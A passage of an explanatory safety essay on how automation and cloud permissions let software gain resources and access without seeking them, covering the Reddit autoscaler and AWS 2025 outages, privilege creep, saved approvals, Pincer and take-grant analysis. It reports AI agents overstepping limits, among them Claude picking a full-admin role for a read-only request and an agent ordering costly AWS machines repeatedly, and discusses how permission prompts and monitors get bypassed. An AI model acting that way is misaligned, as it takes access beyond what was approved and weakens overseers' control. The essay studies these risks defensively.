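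The Register (2016) reports that the outage on 11 August lasted more than an hour and that normal service returned three hours after it began. It also says that the package management system switched ZooKeeper itself back on. Williams's account is more reliable because it comes from the head of the team responsible. It also explains the terminations better, since the autoscaler could terminate servers, whereas ZooKeeper is a registry and only stores information. Ordinary servers were fairly easy to replace, but the new cache servers started empty, and the databases behind them could not handle the requests that the caches would normally have answered.

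To someone reading the logs, this could look like resistance to shutdown. People stopped a program so that it could not interfere with their work. Within half an hour, without anyone ordering a restart, it was running again with all its former powers, and it began destroying machines. An AI system that had arranged its own restart, as Omohundro's chess robot would have reason to do, might leave much the same logs.

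Puppet, a separate program, restarted the autoscaler, as it would have restarted any other program on its list, including one that did nothing at all. The autoscaler did nothing to bring this about. Puppet was following the engineers' written declaration, which they had not updated to match what they did by hand, so it was not acting against their authority. If they had changed the declaration to "stopped", Puppet would have kept the autoscaler off. A system protecting itself would have had a reason to interfere with that change too.

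The autoscaler regained its ability to run and to terminate servers, but this left Reddit with fewer machines overall. Williams suggests that a second safeguard, an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, would have prevented the outage by making the program quit immediately if anything restarted it. If Puppet also managed the script file, though, it might have restored the original version. Reddit was building a replacement autoscaler that would refuse to act on too many servers at once.

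For an AI service, this mechanism matters more when it reverses an engineer's intervention than when it replaces lost servers. Suppose an engineer becomes worried about the claims reader and deletes all ten copies by hand. The declared number is still ten, so Kubernetes starts ten new ones, whatever the model's goals are. If the engineer instead removes the service's Editor role by hand but leaves it in a configuration file, the next automatic run can grant it again. Both would be environment-driven escalation. The intervention can fail without the model resisting it, and an engineer who assumes the first command worked might not check again.

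### The AWS failure of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure that lasted more than 14 hours and again centred on Northern Virginia. Repair slowed recovery at several points. DynamoDB, the database in the retry experiments, also supports many of AWS's own services. Programs find it through DNS, which translates internet names into the numerical addresses of machines.

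DynamoDB's DNS records also had a repair loop. A program called the Planner monitored the health and capacity of the load balancers, which spread requests over many machines, and regularly wrote a new plan for directing traffic to them. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, worked independently in different zones to apply the newest plan. Before starting on a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

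Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the loop emptied the record it was supposed to maintain:

1. One Enactor met unusual delays and had to keep retrying its updates, while the Planner went on producing newer plans.
2. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the new plans everywhere and started a cleanup to delete plans that were much older.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had passed long before, so nothing stopped it.
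4. The cleanup deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and the main address no longer pointed to any machine.

Engineers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when separate programs act in a particular order. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. The automation could therefore no longer correct the bad address, and operators had to step in. They restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

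By then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program keeps a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it must renew by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It closely matches the metastable failures described earlier, because the overload continued after its cause had gone.

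EC2 does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease, so customers received errors reporting insufficient capacity even though physical servers were available. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but a server needed a new lease before EC2 could change the state of the machines on it. EC2 uses leases to track changes such as shutdowns and restarts, so an owner trying to shut down a machine through EC2 might have had to wait. Automation can thus weaken people's control over a running system without giving that system new resources or permissions.

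AWS had no established procedure for this collapse. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management program's machines, which cleared their queues. The program had renewed every lease by 5:28 a.m. A second backlog then formed in the system that gives new virtual machines their network settings, and many new machines started without a working connection.

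This caused false failures in the health checks for AWS's network load balancers. The checking system put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed even where the machines and the load balancers were sound. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so capacity repeatedly left service and came back. This switching overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response that removed whole zones' worth of capacity from some load balancers. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36 a.m. so that all the healthy capacity could return, and turned it on again in the afternoon, after EC2 had recovered.

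Automated repair caused a longer delay at Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data. When the credentials on a Redshift machine expire without renewal, automation replaces the machine. Because EC2 could not start new machines, the replacements stalled halfway and left clusters of machines unable to answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 6:45 a.m., but they did not finish restoring the clusters until 4:05 the next morning, almost 26 hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

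These loops lost access to working machines rather than gaining usable capacity, and engineers had to stop or slow the automation at nearly every stage. Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. AWS is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks shift traffic between zones, much like the limit in Reddit's new autoscaler. EC2's network-settings system will restrict incoming work based on its queue length, and AWS is building tests for lease recovery.

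AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes a large-scale failure of health checks in July 2024. A management system that spread streams of data over many machines had given a few of them an enormous number of small streams. Their status messages, which listed every stream, became too large to process on time and held up messages from other machines. The management system then counted healthy machines as unhealthy and moved their work elsewhere, which overloaded the component that sets up secure connections. The gaming platform's cluster manager had made a similar error when overloaded servers failed to report.

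Engineers restored the service partly by adding capacity for secure connections, which AWS then kept and extended to other regions with the same design. AWS also permanently enlarged its spare storage after the 2011 outage. In both cases, people chose the lasting increase to prevent another failure, which was probably sensible. But a loop's temporary demand can become a permanent allocation when engineers plan for the next emergency.

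Automated cleanup can also remove too much. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that in February a job at the internet company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to the service, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers reversed the change.

### Why quiet gains go unreported

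AWS publishes a report only if a problem breaks something, so these cases can't show whether automation that claims resources usually breaks something soon and attracts attention. AWS promises a public summary when an issue has broad and significant effects on customers, such as the failure of a large share of requests to manage a service. Its list held 18 summaries for 2011 to 2025, little more than one a year. Some large outages are missing. Haranas recounts that drone strikes knocked out power at AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but in July 2026 the newest entry was still the October 2025 failure.

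Companies know about more incidents than they publish. Amazon says it reviews operational incidents internally "irrespective of customer impact". Those reviews might include cases in which automation claimed too many resources without causing harm, but outsiders can't count them.

Collecting reports from many companies doesn't remove the bias. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched a database of more than 10,000 incident reports for terms such as "automated", "self-healing" and "retry storm". The search found 459 reports, and closer reading left 189 in which automation played a part. People had to intervene in 75% of those 189. This is good evidence that automated systems often need human help once an incident is serious enough to write up, but it can't show how often automatic repair fails in general, because a repair that works rarely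 leads to a report.

A repair that works but leaves something behind is even less likely to be noticed. Suppose a repair loop replaces a machine that reads claims, when that machine has only lost its network connection, and the command to delete it fails. When the connection returns, the company has one more machine than it needs, and both machines hold valid credentials. The company still finishes the claims on time, and its bill rises by a few dollars a day.

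## How permissions build up without anyone seeking them

The leftover machine in that example would show up on a bill, but nobody would have a reason to look for its credentials. A *standing permission* stays in force until someone removes it, and *privilege creep* is the build-up of permissions granted for past needs and never withdrawn. An AI system can acquire standing permissions from a default role, the authority of whoever starts it, an engineer's fix for an error message, or an approval that a user saved.

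### Default roles

A new program in the cloud needs a role before it can run, often before anyone knows exactly what the program will do. In August 2026, AWS launched role manager, a feature that chooses the role automatically (AWS, 2026). When an engineer uses AWS's website to create a program on Lambda, role manager finds a template for that kind of program, creates a role from it or reuses one that fits, and attaches the role. AWS explains in a blog post that it can't know which services the engineer's code will call. The role therefore comes with a policy called PowerUserAccess, which lets the program use AWS services generally but not manage roles or account settings.

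The engineer approves all this by clicking "Create". Role manager acts with the engineer's permissions, and according to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*, the engineer doesn't have to do anything else to accept the role. The role stays as it is until someone edits or deletes it, even if the company later switches role manager off. The feature is off by default in most accounts but on in those opened through what AWS calls its new experience, whose owners can't switch it off until they activate advanced features.

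AWS says that a template for a defined task grants only the permissions the task needs. But in AWS's *Overview of role templates*, five of the eight supported services use the broad template. One is EventBridge, which starts a program when a certain event occurs. The blog post presents this as a routine task whose permissions are already worked out.

AWS advises customers to switch role manager off and narrow its roles before putting a program into regular use. An AWS tool compares each role with logged activity and recommends a smaller set of permissions. The customer has to apply the recommendation, but the program will run just as well with the original permissions.

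Platforms for AI agents have had similar defaults. The original setup toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, created a role whenever the developer didn't name one. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* advertises this as "Instant Setup". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the automatic role covered the whole AWS account instead of a single agent. It let an agent read other agents' stored conversations, start other agents and download the packaged code of unrelated programs. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such risks, but AWS confirmed the main point, telling Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system".

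AWS now recommends a newer tool, and the AWS page *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* tells customers to limit broad deployment permissions to development and testing. The sample role on that page is narrower than the one Unit 42 described, but it still lets an agent download any packaged program the account stores in the same region.

On Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, agents ran by default under a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages for the customer. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported in March 2026 that this account could read every file in the project's cloud storage. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to supply their own account. When another security company, XM Cyber, reported related problems with service agents, Google reportedly replied that the services were "working as intended". This answer is defensible, since these accounts exist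 to give Google's services access to customers' data, but it leaves the broad default in place until the customer changes it.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a narrower option, which gives each agent a separate identity that lasts only as long as the agent does. The identity starts with access to models and to the agent's own logs, sessions and memories. Developers have to request it when they create the agent.

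The same page explains how to grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation, including agents that don't exist yet. Google suggests this for common needs like logging and recommends individual grants for sensitive data. If a company ignores that advice and gives all its agents a role that can read customer records, an agent created next year to book meeting rooms will have that role from its first day, which is an example of environment-driven escalation.

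### Authority inherited from a person or program

Many agents use the permissions of the person who starts them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in folders called repositories. The user supplies an access token that works for every repository the user can open. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, but the assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

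By supplying the token, the user approves everything it permits, probably while thinking only of the summary. There is also a good reason to leave the token in place, because one that only allowed reading that repository would stop the assistant from fixing a failing build there an hour later.

Inherited access can grow without any new grant to the agent. If the user joins another project, the same token will give the agent access to that project's repositories too. An auditor who searched for changes to the agent's permissions would find none.

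Programs also pass permissions to other programs. AgentCore's code interpreter, which runs code for agents, has its own role. Unit 42 points out that an agent that calls the interpreter acts with the interpreter's permissions, which may be broader than the agent's. An agent that divides a job among five sub-agents may also give each of them its full credentials, so that six programs can use the same permissions.

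### Grants made to fix an error

When a program lacks a permission it needs, the provider returns an error such as "access denied". Someone then looks for a role that includes the missing permission, grants it and tries again. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user oumaima wrote about having deployed an agent on Vertex AI without being sure which account it was running under. Another participant suggested granting the missing role to the platform's service agent.

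That would probably clear the error. But according to Unit 42, Google creates one such account per project for each product, so any other agent in the project that runs under the same account would also gain the role. We can't tell from one thread how often engineers do this, but the incentive is common. A program stops working and produces an error message identifying what is missing when it has too few permissions, but works normally when it has too many.

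Suppose the claims reader fails because it can't open a new folder. An engineer could write a custom role with the one missing permission, or choose a ready-made role that contains it along with 29 others. Both fix the problem, but the ready-made role is quicker. No later error will draw attention to the 29 extra permissions, and an engineer who notices them may leave them alone in case removing them breaks something.

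Agents now make some of these requests themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access about 12% of the time. If the user agrees, the agent has initiated the gain in access, but it isn't seeking power if the task requires that access.

Agents can also write permission grants themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A separate automatic check detected the mismatch. An engineer in a hurry might have made the same choice, so the case is weak evidence about what Claude was aiming for.

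Other software writes narrower policies. AWS tells customers to generate an agent's permissions from logs of what it has used, and to set a maximum that later changes can't exceed. Unlike error messages, these logs can show that a program has too much access. But they only record past use. If the claims reader needs an archive once a year, its permission to use that archive may look unnecessary for eleven months. Removing the permission would cause another error in the twelfth month, and perhaps another hasty grant.

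### Approvals that users save

Coding agents usually run in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and commands they can use. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes how privilege creep develops there. The user maintains a policy file that lists what the agent may do. When the agent needs something that isn't on the list, it asks the user, who may be working to a deadline. If the user saves the approval, the agent can do the same thing later without asking. Users rarely remove these entries, so the file comes to list everything the agent has ever needed.

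Saved approvals appear to be common and often very broad, according to Anthropic's data. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow programs like Python, which can run almost any code and so have much the same effect. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

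People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that their supervision is different, but not necessarily weaker. That may be true, but interrupting an agent doesn't remove an old permission rule from its settings.

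In August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default on several of its paid plans. In this mode, a classifier, a model that separates safe actions from risky ones, reviews each action in place of the user. Auto mode ignores saved rules broad enough to let any code run, but those rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Rathee and colleagues conclude that auto mode reduces the number of prompts but doesn't solve privilege creep, because the classifier doesn't learn what each user wants to allow, so users still have to maintain the policy file by hand.

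These figures come from the product's maker and cover only one agent. They show how many people have saved a rule, not how many of those rules are still needed.

### How fast permissions accumulate

Suppose the claims team approves three new permissions a week for an agent and never removes any. After a year the agent has 3 × 52 = 156. If each permission instead expires after 30 days, the total levels off at

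permissions held = grants per week × weeks each one lasts = 3 × 30/7 ≈ 13

and stays there however long the agent runs. Occasional reviews do much less. If the team removes 2% of the permissions each week, the agent still has about 98 after a year, and the total continues to rise towards 150, the point at which removals match new grants.

If each permission is needed for only a week, about three are in use at any time. After a year without removals, 153 of the 156 permissions are surplus. With a 30-day expiry, about ten of the 13 are still surplus. Withdrawing each permission when its task ends would remove nearly all of the excess.

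Expiry creates work, though. Suppose one grant in ten meets a permanent need, so someone has to renew it every 30 days. By the end of the year, the team has to answer about 14 renewals on top of 13 new requests in each 30-day period, or 27 in total.

In the model, all permissions count equally and no request overlaps with an earlier one. In practice, growth would slow as the agent's existing permissions covered more of its requests. A single rule that lets the agent run any Python code could also give it more access than a year of narrow grants.

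Measurements of real systems find a large excess of permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's 2023 analysis in which people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held across several clouds. They also cite a 2022 study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that build and test code automatically, to be over-privileged. But one broad role can contain thousands of permissions, which lowers the share in use, and some unused permissions are there for emergencies. In the GitHub study, a workflow with slightly too much access presumably counts the same as one that can change everything. Neither figure measures growth over time, so neither can distinguish privilege creep from roles that were too broad from the start.

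### The case for broad grants

Missing access stops work, and the people who set up a system often can't predict what access it will need. AWS writes that no single least-privilege policy fits every AgentCore project, because the permissions depend on what each project contains. Earlier AWS documentation said that the newer setup tool's policies granted broad access "to facilitate rapid prototyping". A developer testing an idea may delete the project within days, and time spent narrowing its permissions would be wasted. Narrow limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

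Frequent prompts also make people worse at judging them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a strict policy that produces dozens of prompts a day probably gives much less protection than it appears to. It can also lead people to remove the limits. Anthropic reports that the company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks.

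These are good reasons to give generous access during development and to ask people fewer questions, but much weaker reasons to leave the access in place afterwards. People also seem able to pay attention to larger questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

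### Permissions that expire, stretch or shrink

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes keeping standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, such as healthcare, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. If the agent behaved suspiciously, the system would cancel its credentials at once. This would limit approval prompts to the cases where a mistake matters most, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are routine.

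#### Pincer

In Pincer, a system built by Rathee and colleagues, a second language model makes most of these decisions. The first model, the "worker", carries out the task. It starts with only the names and locations of files and has to request access to each one. The second model, the "digital twin", decides whether to grant each request. It learns the user's habits from past instructions, past approvals and records of which files earlier tasks used. Pincer withdraws the access when the task ends, so nobody has to remember to clean up a policy file.

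The twin votes three times on each request, and all three votes must be in favour:

1. It considers the user's instructions and history, with random codes in place of file names so that a misleading name can't influence it.
2. It also reads the file's contents and the worker's reason for wanting it.
3. It compares the request with a list of likely needs that it drew up when the task began.

The operating system enforces the result, which matters because an agent can often reach the same file in many ways, and a rule about commands may miss some of them. If the twin keeps refusing something that the worker needs, it can refer the decision to the user.

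Rathee and colleagues tested Pincer on two invented users, a software developer and a litigator. When the worker asked for a forbidden file, Pincer granted the request 28% of the time for the developer and 8% for the litigator, compared with 49% and 16% for the best of the four other gatekeeping methods. Pincer granted about 90% of legitimate requests, slightly fewer than the other methods, which granted 91% to 98%. The other methods processed two to five times as much text as an agent with no gatekeeper, and Pincer processed two to three times as much as they did. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce this, partly by letting the worker request several files at once.

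The test measured individual decisions, not how access builds up over months. Pincer clearly removes the permissions themselves, but the twin stores past approvals and uses them to judge new requests, so a careless approval could survive as a learned preference. The twin is designed to clear out stale preferences, but how well it does so over a long period remains to be tested.

#### Elastic least privilege

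Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent's access stretches for a task and then returns to a small baseline. The owner sets an outer limit on what the agent can request, and the organisation forbids certain permissions and combinations entirely. Anything above the baseline comes as a lease with an expiry time, and the agent pays for it from a budget that refills steadily. The cost per minute is

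cost = s × sum of (h × w) over all the extra permissions held

Here w is the power of a permission, which in the paper's example is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world, which together would let an attacker use a malicious instruction to steal private files. When one of the three is present, s is 1.5. When two are present, s is 3 and the system always refuses the third.

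Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository after reading public comments, which are untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission would open a channel to the outside, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for 14 minutes, writes for six and then gives up both permissions uses 93 units. One that requests both for 20 minutes at the start uses 240. The agent can see these rates before it acts, so it can compare a narrow plan with a broad one.

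The budget also limits accumulation in a way that expiry dates don't. With a 30-day expiry, an agent that makes three times as many requests ends up with three times as many permissions. In the example, the budget holds at most 600 units and refills at five a minute, and the agent loses all its extra permissions when the budget runs out. Unless the owner approves more, the total power of those permissions can average no more than five over a long period, which is enough for one write permission and two read permissions.

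Parkinson and colleagues propose a design with illustrative numbers and leave open whether agents would respond to the prices. The limit also works only if every credential passes through the system that charges for it. A token that a user once pasted into a tool would bypass that system, so inherited authority would be hard to control. Privilege creep could also return through the baseline permissions. When an agent keeps leasing the same permission, an audit prompts the owner to consider making it permanent, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such additions can amount to too much access even when each one is reasonable.

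#### Permissions that shrink with each delegation

Tomašev and colleagues propose that permissions shrink each time one agent passes work to another. If the claims agent can read and change all claims, and it asks a sub-agent to summarise one customer's file, the sub-agent should be able to read that file and nothing else. They also propose limiting which permissions each agent may pass on, since an agent can be good at its own job but a poor judge of which agents to trust.

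This would prevent full credentials from spreading to every sub-agent, but it wouldn't narrow what the first agent inherited from its user. The first agent also has to predict what each sub-agent will need. If it grants too little, the sub-agent gets an "access denied" error and asks for more, and the quickest fix is again to grant broader access.

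## How much automation could acquire on its own

Scaling gives a program more resources but no new permissions, because it adds copies without changing what each copy may do. If an autoscaler increases the claims reader from ten copies to a thousand, they can get through the files a hundred times faster. But they all act under one role, so they can open only the files that a single copy could. New permissions have to come from a process that can grant them, like the one that assigned an account to the new machines in the original claims example.

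### What stops resource growth

Runaway growth ends at a quota, at a budget, when the provider runs out of machines, or when a person steps in. Suppose a fault makes a service double its machines every ten minutes, starting from ten. After t minutes it has

machines = 10 × 2^(t/10)

A fleet that starts with 10 machines and doubles every 10 minutes reaches a quota of 1,000 when 2^(t/10) = 100, which takes 10 × log₂(100) ≈ 66 minutes. With no quota, continued doubling would require a billion machines after about four and a half hours, and the provider would run out long before that.

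The service's total use depends on how long the fault runs before someone stops it. The table gives this total in machine-hours (one machine running for one hour), calculated as if growth were smooth.

| Time until someone stops it | Machine-hours, quota of 1,000 | Machine-hours, quota of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17 | 17 |
| 1 hour | 151 | 66 |
| 4 hours | 3,131 | 366 |
| 24 hours | 23,131 | 2,366 |

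Before the service reaches its quota, every ten minutes of delay roughly doubles the total. After that, the total is close to the quota multiplied by the delay, and how fast the service grew hardly matters. If the number of machines doubled every five minutes instead of every ten, the 24-hour total under the larger quota would rise by only 2%. An operator who might take a day to notice a fault therefore gains much more from a lower quota than from slower scaling.

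#### Quotas that rise automatically

The table assumes that the quota stays fixed, but customers can let another control loop adjust it. Google Cloud offers a quota adjuster that requests an increase, typically of 10% to 20%, when peak use has come close to a quota. It covers quotas for processors, graphics chips, virtual machines and many other resources. At 20% a time, a quota of 1,000 would pass 2,000 after four increases and 10,000 after 13.

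The quota adjuster never requests a decrease. If a retry storm pushes use up to the quota, the quota may rise and stay higher after the storm ends, so the next fault can push use further before reaching the limit. The higher quota lets the account rent more machines without anyone's approval, but it doesn't add any machines itself.

The adjuster works only if the customer switches it on and the project has enough usage history. Google can refuse its requests, and it makes none if the customer has set a cap by hand. AWS (2025) announced a similar feature that November. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, software judges the feature's requests by preset criteria, which may be stricter than those for requests made by hand.

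Both companies have good reason to offer this, since a service that reaches its quota during a real surge in demand may fail its customers. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* advises customers to consider automatic requests for that reason. But a quota that rises in response to runaway growth doesn't protect against it.

#### Budgets that arrive late

A cloud budget often alerts the customer to spending without capping it. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that spending may pass the threshold before the customer is notified. In the example with a quota of 1,000, the service uses about 9,100 machine-hours during a ten-hour delay. A customer can have the budget trigger an action, such as blocking the creation of new resources, but by then the service has had all its machines for almost nine hours, and the block doesn't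 stop those already running.

Google's new spend caps are closer to a real limit. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) said that they pause a service when its spending reaches a monthly amount, and that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services, including Cloud Run, which starts copies of a program as requests arrive. Ordinary virtual machines aren't among them, so a cap wouldn't stop the thousand machines in the example. Google also lifts each cap automatically at the start of the next month, so a fault that nobody has fixed can start adding charges again.

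### Runaway bills

The best-known runaway bill of this kind came from a March 2020 test at the startup Milkie Way, which its founder describes in *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*. The team ran a program on Cloud Run that collected material from web pages and stored it in Firebase, a Google database. Each copy of the program read one page and passed the links it found to other copies as new requests. The code had no stopping condition, so pages that linked back to each other could keep it going forever. The founder had set a budget of $7 and left Cloud Run at its default maximum of 1,000 copies.

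Over 24 hours, the copies ran for a total of 16,022 hours, an average of about 670 at a time. They read from the database 116 billion times, which at six cents per 100,000 reads cost $69,600, nearly the whole bill. The limit on copies worked, but nothing limited how often each copy could read, and each averaged about 2,000 reads a second. The founder estimates that a limit of two copies would have cut the cost by a factor of 500. This fits the table, where the total is roughly proportional to the limit.

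Billing data lagged about a day behind usage. When the founder opened the account the next afternoon, it showed charges of about $5,000. The total reached $15,000 five minutes later and stopped just under $72,000 after two hours. The two hours in the title refer to this rise in the displayed charges. The copies must have been running for much longer, because 1,000 copies need at least 16 hours to accumulate 16,022 hours of running time. The payment card had a $100 limit, so Google's charge failed and Google suspended the company's accounts. It later waived the bill.

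Most of these figures come only from the founder, but they agree with each other. The program followed a faulty loop, and Cloud Run supplied copies on request. No AI chose to acquire anything, so the case is a fair measure of how much automation can acquire for software with no goals. Cloud Run supplied as many copies as its default limit allowed, which was hundreds of times what the test needed. The program did nothing to keep the copies, and the company lost them when the services shut down.

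A spend cap might have ended the episode early, but it would have tracked only a small part of the cost. Google's list of eligible services includes Cloud Run, which accounted for only about 3% of the bill, but not the database. Good Tech Things' *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, written by a Google employee, calls loops like this "distressingly common across all the clouds".

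In May 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, so that it could index the network (Lan Tian, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, 2026). It said it had a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given it full access to an AWS account. The agent decided it needed five large machines with 48 processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then submitted the same setup template repeatedly, and each time AWS built another set.

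The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS afterwards reduced to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent chose the machines, so the case can't show what automation would acquire by itself, but it does show that the surrounding software didn't block the order. The template was valid, the credential permitted the order, and AWS had no reason to compare it with the size of the task.

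InfoQ also reports a $14,000 charge in a single day at a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month. Thieves had stolen an access key and used it to run AI models. The agency's application was meant to use a small, cheap model, but the key gave access to all the models by default. In this case people, rather than automation, acquired the resources, and the first warning again came through the payment card.

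These cases can't be used to estimate the size of a typical runaway, because people write about the bills that frighten them, but they do show that a one-day delay in detection is realistic for a small team. That delay is avoidable because, according to InfoQ, AWS logs the creation of a machine within minutes, while the cost takes up to a day to appear. In the example with a quota of 1,000, an operator who responds to the log after half an hour stops the fault at 17 machine-hours, compared with 23,131 for one who waits a day for the bill.

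### Can a program ever obtain a given permission?

Permissions don't have a growth rate, so the doubling calculation doesn't apply to them. Access control researchers instead study the *safety question*, which is whether a particular program can ever obtain a particular permission, given who holds which permissions now and the rules for changing them.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that whether a program could ever gain a given permission is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every system. They describe a system as a table with a row for each program and a column for each thing a program might use, including other programs. Each cell lists the program's permissions for that thing. Rules can change these permissions and create or delete rows and columns. For example, a rule might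 let a program that owns a file give another program permission to read it.

The proof uses the table to imitate a computer. Each unit of the computer's memory gets its own row, and a permission in that row stands for the symbol stored there. Each step of the computation becomes a rule that changes a few permissions, and new rows add memory as needed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the rules so that one particular permission appears only if the computation finishes. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore determine whether any given computation will finish, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

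Some real systems can still be analysed. The proof relies on an unlimited supply of new rows, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that a computer can always answer the question when each rule makes only one change. If a system can't create new programs or files, its table has a finite number of possible states, and a computer could in principle check them all. In practice this is infeasible without a shortcut, because even ten programs, ten files and three kinds of permission allow 2^600 tables.

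#### The take-grant model

The *take-grant model*, which Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder analysed in 1977, makes the question easy to answer by restricting the ways permissions can change. The model represents a system as a graph, with arrows for permissions. A program with a *take* arrow to another program can copy any of that program's permissions. A program with a *grant* arrow to another program can pass its own permissions to that program. Programs can also create new points in the graph and give up permissions.

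Suppose a company has a claims reader, a build tool, a deployment tool and a set of payment records:

- The claims reader can take from the build tool.
- The build tool can take from the deployment tool.
- The deployment tool can change the payment records, and it can grant to the claims reader.

The reader starts with no access to the payment records, but it can gain permission to change them in two ways. It can copy the build tool's right to take permissions from the deployment tool, then use that right to copy the deployment tool's permission to change the records. This requires two actions by the reader and none by anything else. Alternatively, the deployment tool can grant the reader that permission in one step, with no action by the reader.

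Deleting the grant arrow stops automation from granting the permission, but the reader could still take it. Deleting the reader's take arrow instead leaves only the route through automation. With both arrows gone, the reader can never reach the records.

If all the programs cooperate, the direction of the arrows doesn't matter. For example, the build tool can obtain the reader's permissions even though the arrow points the other way. The build tool creates a shared folder, the reader takes the right to grant permissions to that folder and puts one there, and the build tool collects it. When every point except the target is an active program, an algorithm only has to check whether a chain of take and grant arrows connects the reader to a program that already has the permission. The algorithm follows each arrow at most once, so it could run quickly even for a company with thousands of roles.

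Assuming cooperation gives a worst case, but environment-driven escalation calls for a narrower check. A program that does nothing can gain a permission only if something else grants it that permission in the last step. So automation could give the claims reader at most the permissions that holders of grant arrows to it have or can get.

On cloud platforms, unlike in the model, software that can edit a role can often add permissions that it doesn't have itself, unless the operator has set an upper limit. For this analysis, a deployment tool that can edit any role without such a limit effectively has every permission in the account, and could give all of them to the reader in one step. People also grant permissions, and if an engineer will add whatever role clears an error message, the reader could acquire nearly any permission. It is therefore more useful to ask what the reader could receive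 without anyone making a decision.

### Reaching further through other agents

An agent can also affect things it has no permission to touch by influencing another agent that has that permission. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege doesn't account for this because it is applied to one identity at a time. Suppose the claims reader writes its summaries to a folder, and a payments agent approves claims based on them. A misleading summary could cause a payment, although the reader has no permission to pay anyone. The take-grant graph wouldn't show this, because no permission has moved between the agents.

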